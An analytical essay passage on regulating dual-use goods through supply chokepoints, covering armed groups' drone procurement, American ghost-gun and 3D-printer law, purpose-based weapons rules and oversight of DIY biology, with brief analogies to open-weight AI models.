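A trader at a border can be a chokepoint for heavy goods because they have to pass through somebody's hands to reach the user. The main lesson for AI models is probably that they lack this chokepoint, since a file of model weights can reach the user without a trader.

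### Why the warning signs were easier to see afterwards

In hindsight, the orders seem full of warning signs. A phone shop bought six tonnes of a material normally sold to paint makers. A car-hire firm in Istanbul paid more than $18,000 for precision equipment that a British company had ordered. The British company's directors were fictitious, and the public register had accepted them without checking. Rassler describes a seller that processed twelve orders for the same batch of drone parts in one day. The orders were worth over $16,000 in total, and all were for delivery to a city an hour's drive from Islamic State territory.

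Conflict Armament Research groups these signs by whether they concern the customer, the payer, the recipient or the route, and says that no sign or combination of signs proves wrongdoing. Relatives buy things for one another as favours, new customers sometimes place large orders, and many suppliers deal with foreign clients only by email. Another weakness of the list is that it comes from orders already linked to the Islamic State, and nobody counted how often the same signs appear in the ordinary trade of a Turkish border town.

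An invented example shows how much that number matters. Suppose 100 out of a million orders are for an armed group, and a certain warning sign appears on 80 per cent of those orders and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. A seller who investigates every order with the sign will catch 80 of the 100 but will also investigate about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one suspicion in a hundred will be correct. If the seller investigates only orders with two such signs, equally common and independent of each other, the number of investigations falls to about 164, of which 64 will be of orders for the armed group.

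Two signs together are therefore far more useful than one, but in these cases different companies usually saw them. The distributor in Istanbul knew that a phone shop had ordered six tonnes of its product. A supplier in Germany knew that a restaurant-till company wanted a drone part sent to a phone shop in Turkey. Neither company had reason to know about the other's order. Manufacturers generally saw even less, because they sold to regional distributors and never dealt with the final customer. Investigators could connect the sales years later because they used the captured goods to identify which of many thousands of sales to examine. For the fertiliser alone, they went through more than 2,800 transactions.

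Sellers did sometimes notice suspicious orders or buyers at the time. A company in North America cancelled an order for ten surveillance detectors because the delivery address didn't match the one on the buyer's payment account. Several contractors on another project dropped the same British front company after becoming suspicious of it. Comparing addresses is a routine fraud check that requires no knowledge of weapons. Rassler proposes an automated version, like the systems banks use against money laundering, that would compare purchases across many sellers. It would bring together warning signs scattered among sellers, but somebody would have to persuade them to share their customers' data.

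### Similar groups with different results in the Sahel

Drone attacks have since spread to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and to the region around Lake Chad. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Four armed groups in the region now fly armed drones. After one group uses a new technique, another may adopt it in as little as two months.

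The two most active groups in Mali have developed very differently. JNIM, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, carried out the region's first documented drone strike in September 2023 and has carried out more than any other group since. It has shown no new capability for over a year, and mostly drops explosives from reusable drones. The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist movement, began its own strikes about ten months after JNIM and soon became more skilled. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao.

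Both groups operate in the same country and can presumably buy mostly the same commercial drones, so access to parts is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Outside training may explain some of it. Goxho (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists are training the separatists to use drones against Russian forces in northern Mali.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimated how much preparation the attacks had required by taking figures on pilot training from Ukraine and adjusting them for ten local conditions, including heat, dust and the availability of simulators. By their estimate, JNIM's first strike took about three months to prepare, and its first combined drone and ground attack across a border took about fourteen. The attack at Gao would have required roughly 8,600 hours of training and the loss of about 180 practice drones. These figures are model estimates, since nobody has published the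 groups' own training records. A group that learned faster than the Ukrainians, or accepted more failures, would have needed less preparation.

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that the groups probably lack drones more than skill. The groups have demonstrated every advanced tactic in the region but use none of them on a large scale. JNIM's preference for reusable drones fits this explanation. But Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the separatists' small number of drone strikes in a major offensive in April 2026 partly to a shortage of operators, so skill evidently still matters.

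If drones are the scarce item, controls on supply could be useful even where they can't stop a group from acquiring a capability. A limit on bulk purchases might hold a group to ten attacks instead of a hundred. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. An armed group can't buy nearly that many from shops, so it would need its own industry or a state's help.

Unlike the Islamic State in Iraq, the groups in the Sahel have met almost no resistance to their drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents. The continued growth of the attacks is consistent with the view that countermeasures helped to end the Islamic State's campaign, but the two wars differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison.

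### Learning to build

The Houthis, who control north-western Yemen, have had state backing. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* examines more than 800 missile and drone components that forces in the Red Sea seized in 2024 and 2025. It reports a continuing supply of equipment from Iran, along with parts that have many ordinary uses. The National (2026) reports that the 2025 seizures included 750 tonnes of munitions and hardware, and that the weapons came in parts with coded labels. The Jerusalem Post adds that some of the electronics were less than two years old. A sponsor that selects and labels the parts does much of the work that the Islamic State's buyers had to do themselves.

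Even very large seizures can give a misleading picture of what gets through. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on a database of about 140 seizures of goods bound for the Houthis. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but the authorities have captured only five motors for them during the war, all in one shipment. An investigator who knew only about the seized goods might conclude that the Houthis had hardly any missiles. When the authorities close one route, the people who manage the supply use another, and they mix parts with lawful cargo.

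The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, based on more than 250 interviews, describes how Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah bring other groups to this level. They train a group, arm it, and eventually teach it to build weapons from commercial components. Hezbollah started low on this "capability ladder". In 2005 it had received three Iranian drones, but one had crashed and another needed an Iranian technician to repair it. By 2024 the Houthis could maintain their own. Many armed groups receive foreign help without getting nearly so far. The Century Foundation attributes this to the need for internal knowledge, networks and access to supplies together, and finds that a group with all three becomes much harder to uproot.

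This account relies heavily on officials and members of the groups, who may have reasons to exaggerate. Shipping data, satellite images and seizure records support parts of it, but they are more useful for tracking goods than for establishing what someone learned in a training camp. The general claim that teaching matters has wider support, since the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research also found that some armed groups were already passing on their knowledge of drones to others.

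The Century Foundation's two reports disagree somewhat about what governments can do. *Beyond the Axis* describes a supply system with no clear points of failure, while *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* recommends concentrating on critical chokepoints. They are compatible if the aim is, as the second report puts it, to slow the Houthis down and raise their costs. Some parts may also be hard to replace. In 2020 Conflict Armament Research found that the Houthis made some drone components themselves but still bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

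Mexican drug cartels carried out 221 attacks involving drones between 2020 and 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Because most of the drones' components are legal goods, Doctor and Elson (2026), in *Identifying and Characterizing Cartel Drone Supply Chain Pathways*, recommend concentrating on trusted buyers, technical specialists, delivery routes and workshops instead of particular products. Conflict Armament Research's *Faster, Higher, Further*, a 2026 digest on armed groups' drones, likewise favours field monitoring and supply-chain investigations combined with coordinated measures. The case for this approach is plausible, but the evidence for it is descriptive, covering how networks operate, and none of these works compares places that targeted networks with places that restricted products.

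Even the Islamic State, which had territory, money and a weapons bureaucracy, needed more than parts. It bought plans for a jet engine to power a larger drone, and hardware for an automated system to track aircraft. Investigators learned of one engine in Mosul, whose condition suggested that technicians had tried and failed to start it. They found no evidence that anyone had completed the tracking system.

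These failures are on record only because the group was important enough for people to search its workshops and trace its purchases. A few people who bought a drone, failed to arm it and gave up would have left almost no trace. Such failures could be common. Few governments in the UN drone survey had seen armed groups turn drones into weapons. The most prominent use was surveillance, though many groups may never have wanted more than that. The field evidence therefore comes mostly from determined groups with money, territory or a sponsor. It can't show how many weaker groups gave up because they lacked a part or a teacher, or because a seller became suspicious.

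## Statutes and court rulings on printed guns

The drone investigations concern armed groups, but American gun law has to deal with individuals who make guns at home, including beginners. Legislators have tried to regulate these guns at five points.

| Point of control | Who must comply | How officials enforce it | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame or receiver | Businesses that make, import or sell guns | Licences, serial numbers, sales records, background checks | Making the part at home |
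| Kit of parts | Businesses that sell nearly complete kits | The same duties as for a finished gun | Selling the parts separately, or a less complete kit |
| Design file | People who publish or share it | Criminal charges, civil lawsuits | Copies already in circulation or on foreign sites |
| Printer | Businesses and individuals who sell printers | Court orders, claims for damages | Older printers, altered software, home-built machines |
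| Finished gun | Whoever makes or holds it | Seizure and prosecution | Keeping the gun out of sight |

### The part that counts as the gun

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make, import or deal in firearms to hold a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. They must also put a serial number on the frame or receiver of each gun they make or import, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The act treats this part, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right. These duties don't apply to most other parts. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the act, accepts that it can't regulate a standalone trigger, barrel, stock or magazine.

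Regulating only the frame worked because every gun needs one and, in 1968, hardly anyone could make one at home. According to ATF, the machinery, materials and designs were far too expensive for individuals. In the required-steps model, getting a frame was a step with few ways to do it. Cheaper tools, stronger plastics and 3D printers have since added alternatives. Federal law generally lets people who can legally own guns make them for personal use without a licence or serial number, so a home-made frame never passes through a business that has to run a background check.

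Companies also began selling almost-finished frames, on the theory that these did not yet legally count as frames. Some sold them in kits with all the other parts of a pistol. Buyers no longer needed much skill, and sellers required no background check.

### What the Supreme Court decided about kits

ATF responded with a rule in 2022, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered a challenge to two of its provisions in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). One defines "firearm" to include a weapon parts kit that is designed to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, or that someone may readily complete, assemble or convert to do so. The other defines "frame or receiver" to include a partially complete, disassembled or nonfunctional one that is designed to work as a frame or receiver, or that someone may readily make work as one. ATF considers several factors when it applies "readily" to a product, including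 how long and how difficult the work is, what expertise and equipment it requires, and whether the other necessary parts are available. The rule does not cover a raw casting or similar blank until it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon.

Gun manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its application to a particular product. They argued that the 1968 act does not cover any kits or unfinished frames, however little work is needed to complete them. A federal district court agreed and struck the rule down. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, largely upheld that decision.

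A single counterexample defeats a claim that broad. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court found one for each provision and upheld the rule by seven votes to two. For kits, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited "Buy Build Shoot" as the counterexample, which contained every component of a semiautomatic pistol. An ATF tester who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

Gorsuch first had to establish that the kit was a "weapon". "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something made for a purpose, and people often use such words for unfinished things. An author may call an unfinished manuscript a novel, and someone who buys an unassembled table from IKEA may say they bought a table. The act also counts starter guns as weapons, although they normally fire blanks and must be converted to fire bullets. A person without special knowledge can convert one in less than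 an hour. The Court used that conversion as its standard for "readily" and found that the kit took no more time or skill to complete.

The court reasoned similarly about frames. One of the same company's unfinished frames could be finished in minutes. Another part of the act requires serial numbers on the frames of some incomplete weapons, so Congress evidently used "frame" to include unfinished ones. ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers conceded that they did not object to that earlier practice.

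In the Court's view, the challengers' best argument was that Congress had expressly covered parts elsewhere in the law. The legal definition of a destructive device, a category that includes bombs, covers a "combination of parts" from which someone may readily assemble one. The definition of a gun has no such phrase. Gorsuch agreed that the gun definition must therefore be narrower, but not that it excludes every kit.

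The Court did not decide how far the act reaches. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Some kits may be so incomplete, or so hard to assemble, that nobody could fairly call them weapons, and a seller can still go to court over a particular product. The justices also did not decide which test courts should apply to facial challenges of this kind, because the parties had not argued the question.

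### When a set of parts counts as the finished thing

The ruling supports the broader legal idea that a set of parts can count as the thing it is meant to become. In the kit case, this depended on the parts being together, their purpose being obvious and little work remaining. The seller supplied much of the evidence, including the kit's name, which Gorsuch said practically described its purpose.

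This suggests that sellers could avoid the rule by splitting the parts between two shops, one selling the unfinished frame and the other everything else, so that neither sells a kit. ATF can consider whether other parts are available, but the less complete a product is, the harder it is to call it a weapon. Regulating kits therefore works best against sellers who bundle the parts for convenience. This still has some value, because beginners are the people who most need a complete set with instructions. That approach would not have covered the shops that supplied the Islamic State, because they sold ordinary drones and antennas that the group assembled itself.

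The reasoning in *VanDerStok* hardly fits the release of an open-weight model, which has no single obvious purpose. It fits better when someone packages a model stripped of its safeguards with tools and instructions and advertises the result for fraud. Even then, the ruling interprets only one gun statute, and a legislature would have to write comparable language for software.

### The long dispute over gun files

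A design file is further from a finished gun than a kit is. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that publishes gun designs, put files for a single-shot plastic pistol online. Within days the State Department demanded that it take them down. The department argued that posting the files might count as exporting technical data about arms, which requires a licence, because foreigners could download them. Defense Distributed complied, but other people had already copied the files and posted them elsewhere.

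Defense Distributed sued in 2015 together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish the files while the case continued, without deciding whether they were protected speech. The judges reasoned that files published in the meantime would stay available for good, so a temporary order allowing publication would have permanent effects. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about publishing model weights.

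The federal government settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication and pay part of the organisation's legal costs. Washington and other states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on 31 July, the day before the files were due to be relaunched. In 2020 the government moved control of such files to the Commerce Department, whose export rules require a licence to post gun files that a machine can use directly.

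In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action if Defense Distributed kept publishing gun files for use by the state's residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a law the state passed later that year, which made it a crime to distribute instructions or code for printing a gun or its components to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

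Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged New Jersey's actions, and the case moved between courts for years. A judge in Texas transferred it to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was unlawful, and the New Jersey court declined to send the case back. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled unanimously for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

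Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the organisation had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision, Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier* reads the ruling broadly, as confirmation that states may restrict the sharing of such files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) complains that the judges relied largely on technicalities and supposed gaps in the record. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the ruling does seem to be that narrow, so another publisher with a fuller account of what its files express might get further.

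The Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take it. They want the justices to decide whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. They say appeals courts now disagree on this. Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that New Jersey's response was due on 11 September, and stresses that the petition is only a request for review.

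### Are gun files speech?

The argument for protecting the files as speech is that designers use them to exchange ideas, criticise one another's work and teach. A printed book of gun blueprints would normally count as speech, and it seems odd that the same information should lose protection because a computer can read it. No gun exists until somebody decides to print one, and the state can punish that person. This view has some precedent in American courts. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas about programming.

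The counter-argument is that a gun file is functional. A person can download it and print a gun part without reading or understanding any of it. On this view, the state regulates the file only because of what it does. The Second Circuit took a middle position in a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs. It held that code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

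The middle position is probably the most convincing, since recipes and blueprints are also functional and are still considered speech. If the files count as speech, New Jersey must defend its law with evidence that the restriction does some good; otherwise it hardly has to defend the law at all. Judges would also have to decide whether model weights count as speech.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that new charges for sharing files for printed guns won't keep the files from lawbreakers but will frighten people doing lawful work. EFF also reports that Colorado legislators dropped a similar proposal over free-speech concerns. EFF's point about lawbreakers is strong for someone who already knows what to look for. But a prosecution may still persuade large, searchable sites to remove the files, which would matter more to a casual user.

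Other states restrict the distribution of gun-making code. California allows civil lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute it, with some exceptions, and amended its ghost-gun laws again in 2025 with AB 1263 (LegiScan, *CA AB1263*, 2025). New York has made it a felony to distribute or sell the code without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, according to Barros Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Barros Farrar also notes that *VanDerStok* does not settle whether code is more like speech or a gun component.

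### New York's rule for printers

Files for gun parts are easy to copy, but making the parts still requires a machine. On 27 May 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that will require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. New York was the first state to pass such a requirement (Mir, 2026, *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*).

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the technical definitions. A printer must have "blocking technology", meaning hardware or software that can prevent a job from starting until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has evaluated the file. The algorithm must determine whether the file would produce a firearm or an illegal part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, any major component, and devices that turn a semiautomatic gun into a machine gun.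 The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut objects out of solid material.

None of this applies yet. State agencies and the State University of New York had 90 days from the law's effective date to convene experts in printing, AI, digital security, gun regulation and public safety. The experts have a year to recommend minimum standards, including how well an algorithm must perform and how to make the technology harder to circumvent. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. Stevenson, in *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, says the ban will probably start in 2029.

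New York enacted the requirement before knowing whether anyone could meet it, and it may start later or never. If the experts conclude that it is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue any rules until they change their minds.

Once in force, the ban will apply to anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state, including private sellers. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and order repayment. Anyone harmed by a violation can also sue. The $5,000 penalty for each unlawful sale applies only to members of the gun industry, so an ordinary electronics shop may not face it. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can buy an unrestricted printer if the attorney general approves the purchase in writing.

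The law does nothing about printers people already own. The head of an industry association puts the number worldwide at more than 3 million (Lieb 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). A New Yorker could also use a printer in another state or build one, since hobbyists have long made them from common motors, electronics and free software. The printer is itself an assembled product, so controlling it raises the substitution problem again.

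### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

The main technical objection is that a part's shape does not reveal its purpose. Fabbaloo asks in *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) how software could distinguish a gun barrel from a tube, or a replica weapon from a real one. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hook resembles a part for converting a gun to automatic fire. A check strict enough to catch altered gun designs will also block more harmless objects, such as hooks and pipes.

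Supporters reply that searching for similar shapes is an established technique. An employee of Physna, which develops such software, told Lieb that it was "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for close copies of known designs. New York's law also allows the state to build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, against which developers can test their algorithms. It is much less clear that matching shapes would work against someone who changes a design to evade detection.

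Gun parts are probably rare among print jobs, so most of the jobs that even a good algorithm blocks could be harmless, as with the warning signs in drone orders. If one job in 100,000 were for a gun part and the software wrongly blocked one harmless job in 1,000, it would block about 100 harmless jobs for each gun part. The experts therefore need to set both a detection target and a limit on false alarms. Printer owners might tolerate false alarms if they could appeal quickly, but without quick appeals, false alarms might ruin a small workshop.

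Another objection is that many printers run open-source firmware, built-in software that owners can inspect and change. They can presumably remove the check, much as the user of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Legislators can forbid such changes, but EFF argues that this would take away people's control of their own devices and lock them into one manufacturer's products. EFF called California's first draft a gift to the biggest printer makers. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reports that New York worked with manufacturers on its law and that a printer maker promised to install the technology.

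Software inside the printer could check a design without sending it anywhere, but it may need more computing power than a machine costing a few hundred dollars has. Mir warns that if the printer sends each file to an online service, people would have to expose unpublished artwork and trade secrets to it. Online checking would also require a connection and a service that someone maintains for as long as the printer lasts. Nobody can estimate the cost well until the experts say which arrangement they want.

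Supporters' strongest reply is that the technology doesn't have to stop everyone. Barros Farrar describes it as a bet that most people who might have tried to print a gun won't bother if it takes more effort. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 that the law could be a "complete game changer". Although the Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, its head told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

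Recent cases don't settle the disagreement. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists Californian examples, including an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The case is good evidence that a teenager can make printed guns, but weaker evidence that blocking software would have stopped this one, since someone who makes that many guns is persistent. Such software might discourage people who would print one gun out of curiosity, but they rarely appear in police reports.

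### California's law and other states' proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026, as part of the package announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The law is much weaker than the bill as introduced. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* describes an earlier draft under which the state would have published a list of approved printers, and a seller of any other model would have faced a penalty of up to $25,000. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns. Legislators removed all three provisions.

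The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, makes the requirement for blocking technology depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for the technology. If it has, and the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to set minimum requirements. Sellers must comply a year later. If ASTM published in mid-2027 and the department used all its time, the requirement would begin in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

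For now, the law requires nothing of printer manufacturers. The final text has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices. The printed-gun law exempts printers used only to make film and theatre props, and it protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

The long wait is a partial concession to the critics. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), a campaign notice from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, urged a veto, citing printing professionals who say nobody can build the technology. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists community workshops and the Software Freedom Conservancy among the other opponents. If the critics are right about feasibility, the requirement should never take effect. It would still take effect if the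 technology is feasible but easy to evade, because the feasibility condition doesn't require evidence that fewer people will make guns.

Legislators in Washington considered banning the sale of printers without blocking software before New York acted (Fabbaloo, *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*), but New York was the first to enact such a ban. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) instead proposed criminal background checks for anyone buying a printer capable of making a gun. These checks would avoid the problem of recognising shapes, but they would treat every school and hobbyist as a gun buyer and would not stop someone with a clean record from buying a printer to make guns.

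Most states that have acted on printed guns regulate the finished weapon. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to a count by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety that Lieb cites. Federal law bars people with felony convictions from having any gun, and bars everyone from having guns that metal detectors can't pick up. These rules apply however the person obtained the parts, so substituting other parts doesn't avoid them. But police have to find the gun to enforce them. Supporters of printer controls hope to make the existing bans harder to ignore, while the National Rifle Association replies that the controls will affect only law-abiding people.

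### Three other ways to regulate combinations

Gun law mostly regulates an object according to what it is or how close it is to becoming a gun, while other areas of law regulate individually harmless parts according to their purpose or what they form together.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, and the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with the permitted purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but only to determine what governments must declare and open to inspection. A government that invents an unlisted poison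 for use in war still breaks the treaty.

The reference to types and quantities lets officials infer purpose without a confession. Six tonnes of an industrial material, for example, is a strange order for a phone shop. The inference is not proof, and a small amount may fit either a lawful purpose or a criminal one. Officials cannot draw the same inference from files, because a person who downloads a model has one copy whether the purpose is research or fraud.

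A definition based on purpose can be too broad. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread chemicals on a car door and a mailbox to injure her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to make such a local crime a chemical weapons offence.

US secrecy rules can restrict a combination of facts without proof of bad purpose. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. The connection must also meet the normal test for secrecy, which is that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Officials therefore have to show what the combination adds, as assessors of marginal risk do.

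The rule applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private person who reaches the same conclusion from public sources, with or without an AI model, normally breaks no secrecy rule. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because American law treats some information about them as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had used only public sources. The order did not stop others from compiling the same facts, and the government dropped the case some months later, after another publication had printed similar information.

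Offences of holding parts with intent depend most directly on the person's purpose. The American definition of a destructive device includes parts designed or intended to convert an object into one, if someone could readily assemble the device from them. If the parts have ordinary uses, the case depends on intent. In *United States v. Fredman* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction for holding components of commercial explosives because prosecutors had not proved that the defendant intended to use them as a weapon. Proof of intent usually comes from messages, plans or other purchases.

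British prosecutors initially have less to prove. Under section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it is an offence to possess an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. If the defendant produces evidence of an innocent purpose, prosecutors must disprove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt. The low threshold lets police intervene before an attack, but it risks punishing people for what they read. In 2008 the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of five young men who had possessed extremist material, much of it on computers, holding that there must be a direct connection between the article and the intended act of terrorism.

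Offences of this kind could apply to someone who downloads a gun file or an AI model as part of a planned attack, without affecting other users. But the file is the same for everyone, so evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere. Police would need a tip, an intercepted message or a suspicious purchase to know to investigate.

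## The oversight record of DIY biology and DNA synthesis

American oversight of amateur biology relied at first on the hobbyists themselves. They wrote codes of conduct, and the FBI got to know them in the hope that they would report anyone whose behavior worried them. Governments have since put more effort into regulating the companies that sell synthetic DNA, because there are fewer of them and they are much easier to find than hobbyists.

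### Community laboratories and their codes

DIYbio.org, the main network for DIY biology, started in 2008, and Genspace, one of the first community laboratories, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Members of a community laboratory pay a fee, take a safety course and share equipment that few of them could afford alone. Typical projects include making harmless bacteria glow and testing whether the fish in a restaurant is the species on the menu.

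In 2011 DIYbio groups drafted two codes of ethics, one at a meeting in London and the other at a meeting in San Francisco. Both codes include openness, safe practice and exclusively peaceful purposes, and the European code adds accountability for one's actions. Neither code established a body to investigate complaints or expel anyone. A laboratory can turn away a member who breaks its rules, but that person can continue working at home.

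Practical help with safety came later. DIYbio.org ran a service that let amateurs ask volunteer biosafety professionals questions. In 2020, people from several community laboratories published a biosafety handbook that covered topics such as training, waste and which organisms to keep out of the lab. This advice is probably more useful than the codes to well-meaning amateurs, because an instruction to "be safe" does not tell a beginner how to dispose of a used culture dish.

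### The FBI's outreach

The FBI's relations with amateurs started badly. In 2004 emergency workers came to the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, just after his wife died, and noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were generally considered harmless, and he had obtained them for an art project. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he got them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

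The FBI later tried a friendlier approach. Agents from its weapons of mass destruction directorate visited community laboratories and spoke at student competitions, and in 2012 the bureau brought amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California. It wanted them to know the weapons specialist at their local field office and to call if something seemed wrong. The amateurs gained some protection against another case like Kurtz's, since an agent who has seen a community laboratory is less likely to mistake one for a weapons workshop.

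Some European hobbyists disliked the idea of an American police agency recruiting them as lookouts. The approach could also reach only people who were willing to meet agents. A 2013 survey of 305 DIY biologists by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home. This offers some evidence that amateurs mostly work where others can see them, though secretive people are presumably also less likely to answer surveys.

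### Rules that bind amateurs

Some binding laws apply to amateur biologists in the United States. Anyone who holds select agents, the government's term for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, must register and pass a security check. Possessing any biological agent is also a crime if a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar test.

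There is a large gap between these rules and ordinary hobby work. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, describes the select agent programme as the only federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties. Most other federal policies are guidance or apply only to federally funded research, although private organisations do roughly a quarter of American pathogen research.

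Germany's Genetic Engineering Act allows genetic engineering only in facilities that the authorities have registered or approved, under a qualified project leader. When kits for editing bacteria at home went on sale online, the federal consumer protection office warned in January 2017 that using one outside such a facility could bring a fine of up to €50,000. Releasing the modified organisms could bring up to three years in prison. Amateurs can still do biology that doesn't involve genetic engineering, or join a registered laboratory.

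Two months later, Bavarian officials found disease-causing bacteria in kits from The ODIN, an American company, that should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to healthy users to be low. Official testing found contamination that a home user would have had little chance of spotting and that a code of conduct could not have revealed. The drawback of Germany's strict law is that it also covers experiments that American schoolchildren do in class.

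### What a clean record proves

No known attack or serious outbreak has come from a community laboratory, and many of these laboratories adopted safety rules without being legally required to. Supporters of self-governance reasonably cite both facts, but the people who helped write those rules were probably the least likely to cause trouble.

The record is also too small to support strong conclusions about rare events. If 100 community laboratories had each operated for 15 years without a serious accident, they would have accumulated 1,500 laboratory-years. By a standard statistical rule, the highest accident rate compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by 1,500, or one accident per 500 laboratory-years. The 100 laboratories could therefore still have a serious accident every five years on average. If only half of all accidents become known, the limit doubles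 to one per 250. The record is decent evidence that accidents are not common, but it can't rule out a one-in-a-million disaster, which is the kind people worry about in biology.

Self-governance has also failed in public. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who runs The ODIN, injected himself with gene-editing material at a conference in San Francisco. Many other biohackers criticised this but had no way to stop him, and he later expressed regret. The authorities concentrated on sellers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that selling gene therapy products for self-administration is illegal, and California passed a law requiring warnings on gene therapy kits.

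### Who would notice an unregistered laboratory?

The home laboratory that police raided in Las Vegas in early 2026 shows how long a private collection of biological material can go unnoticed, although it was not a DIY biology project.

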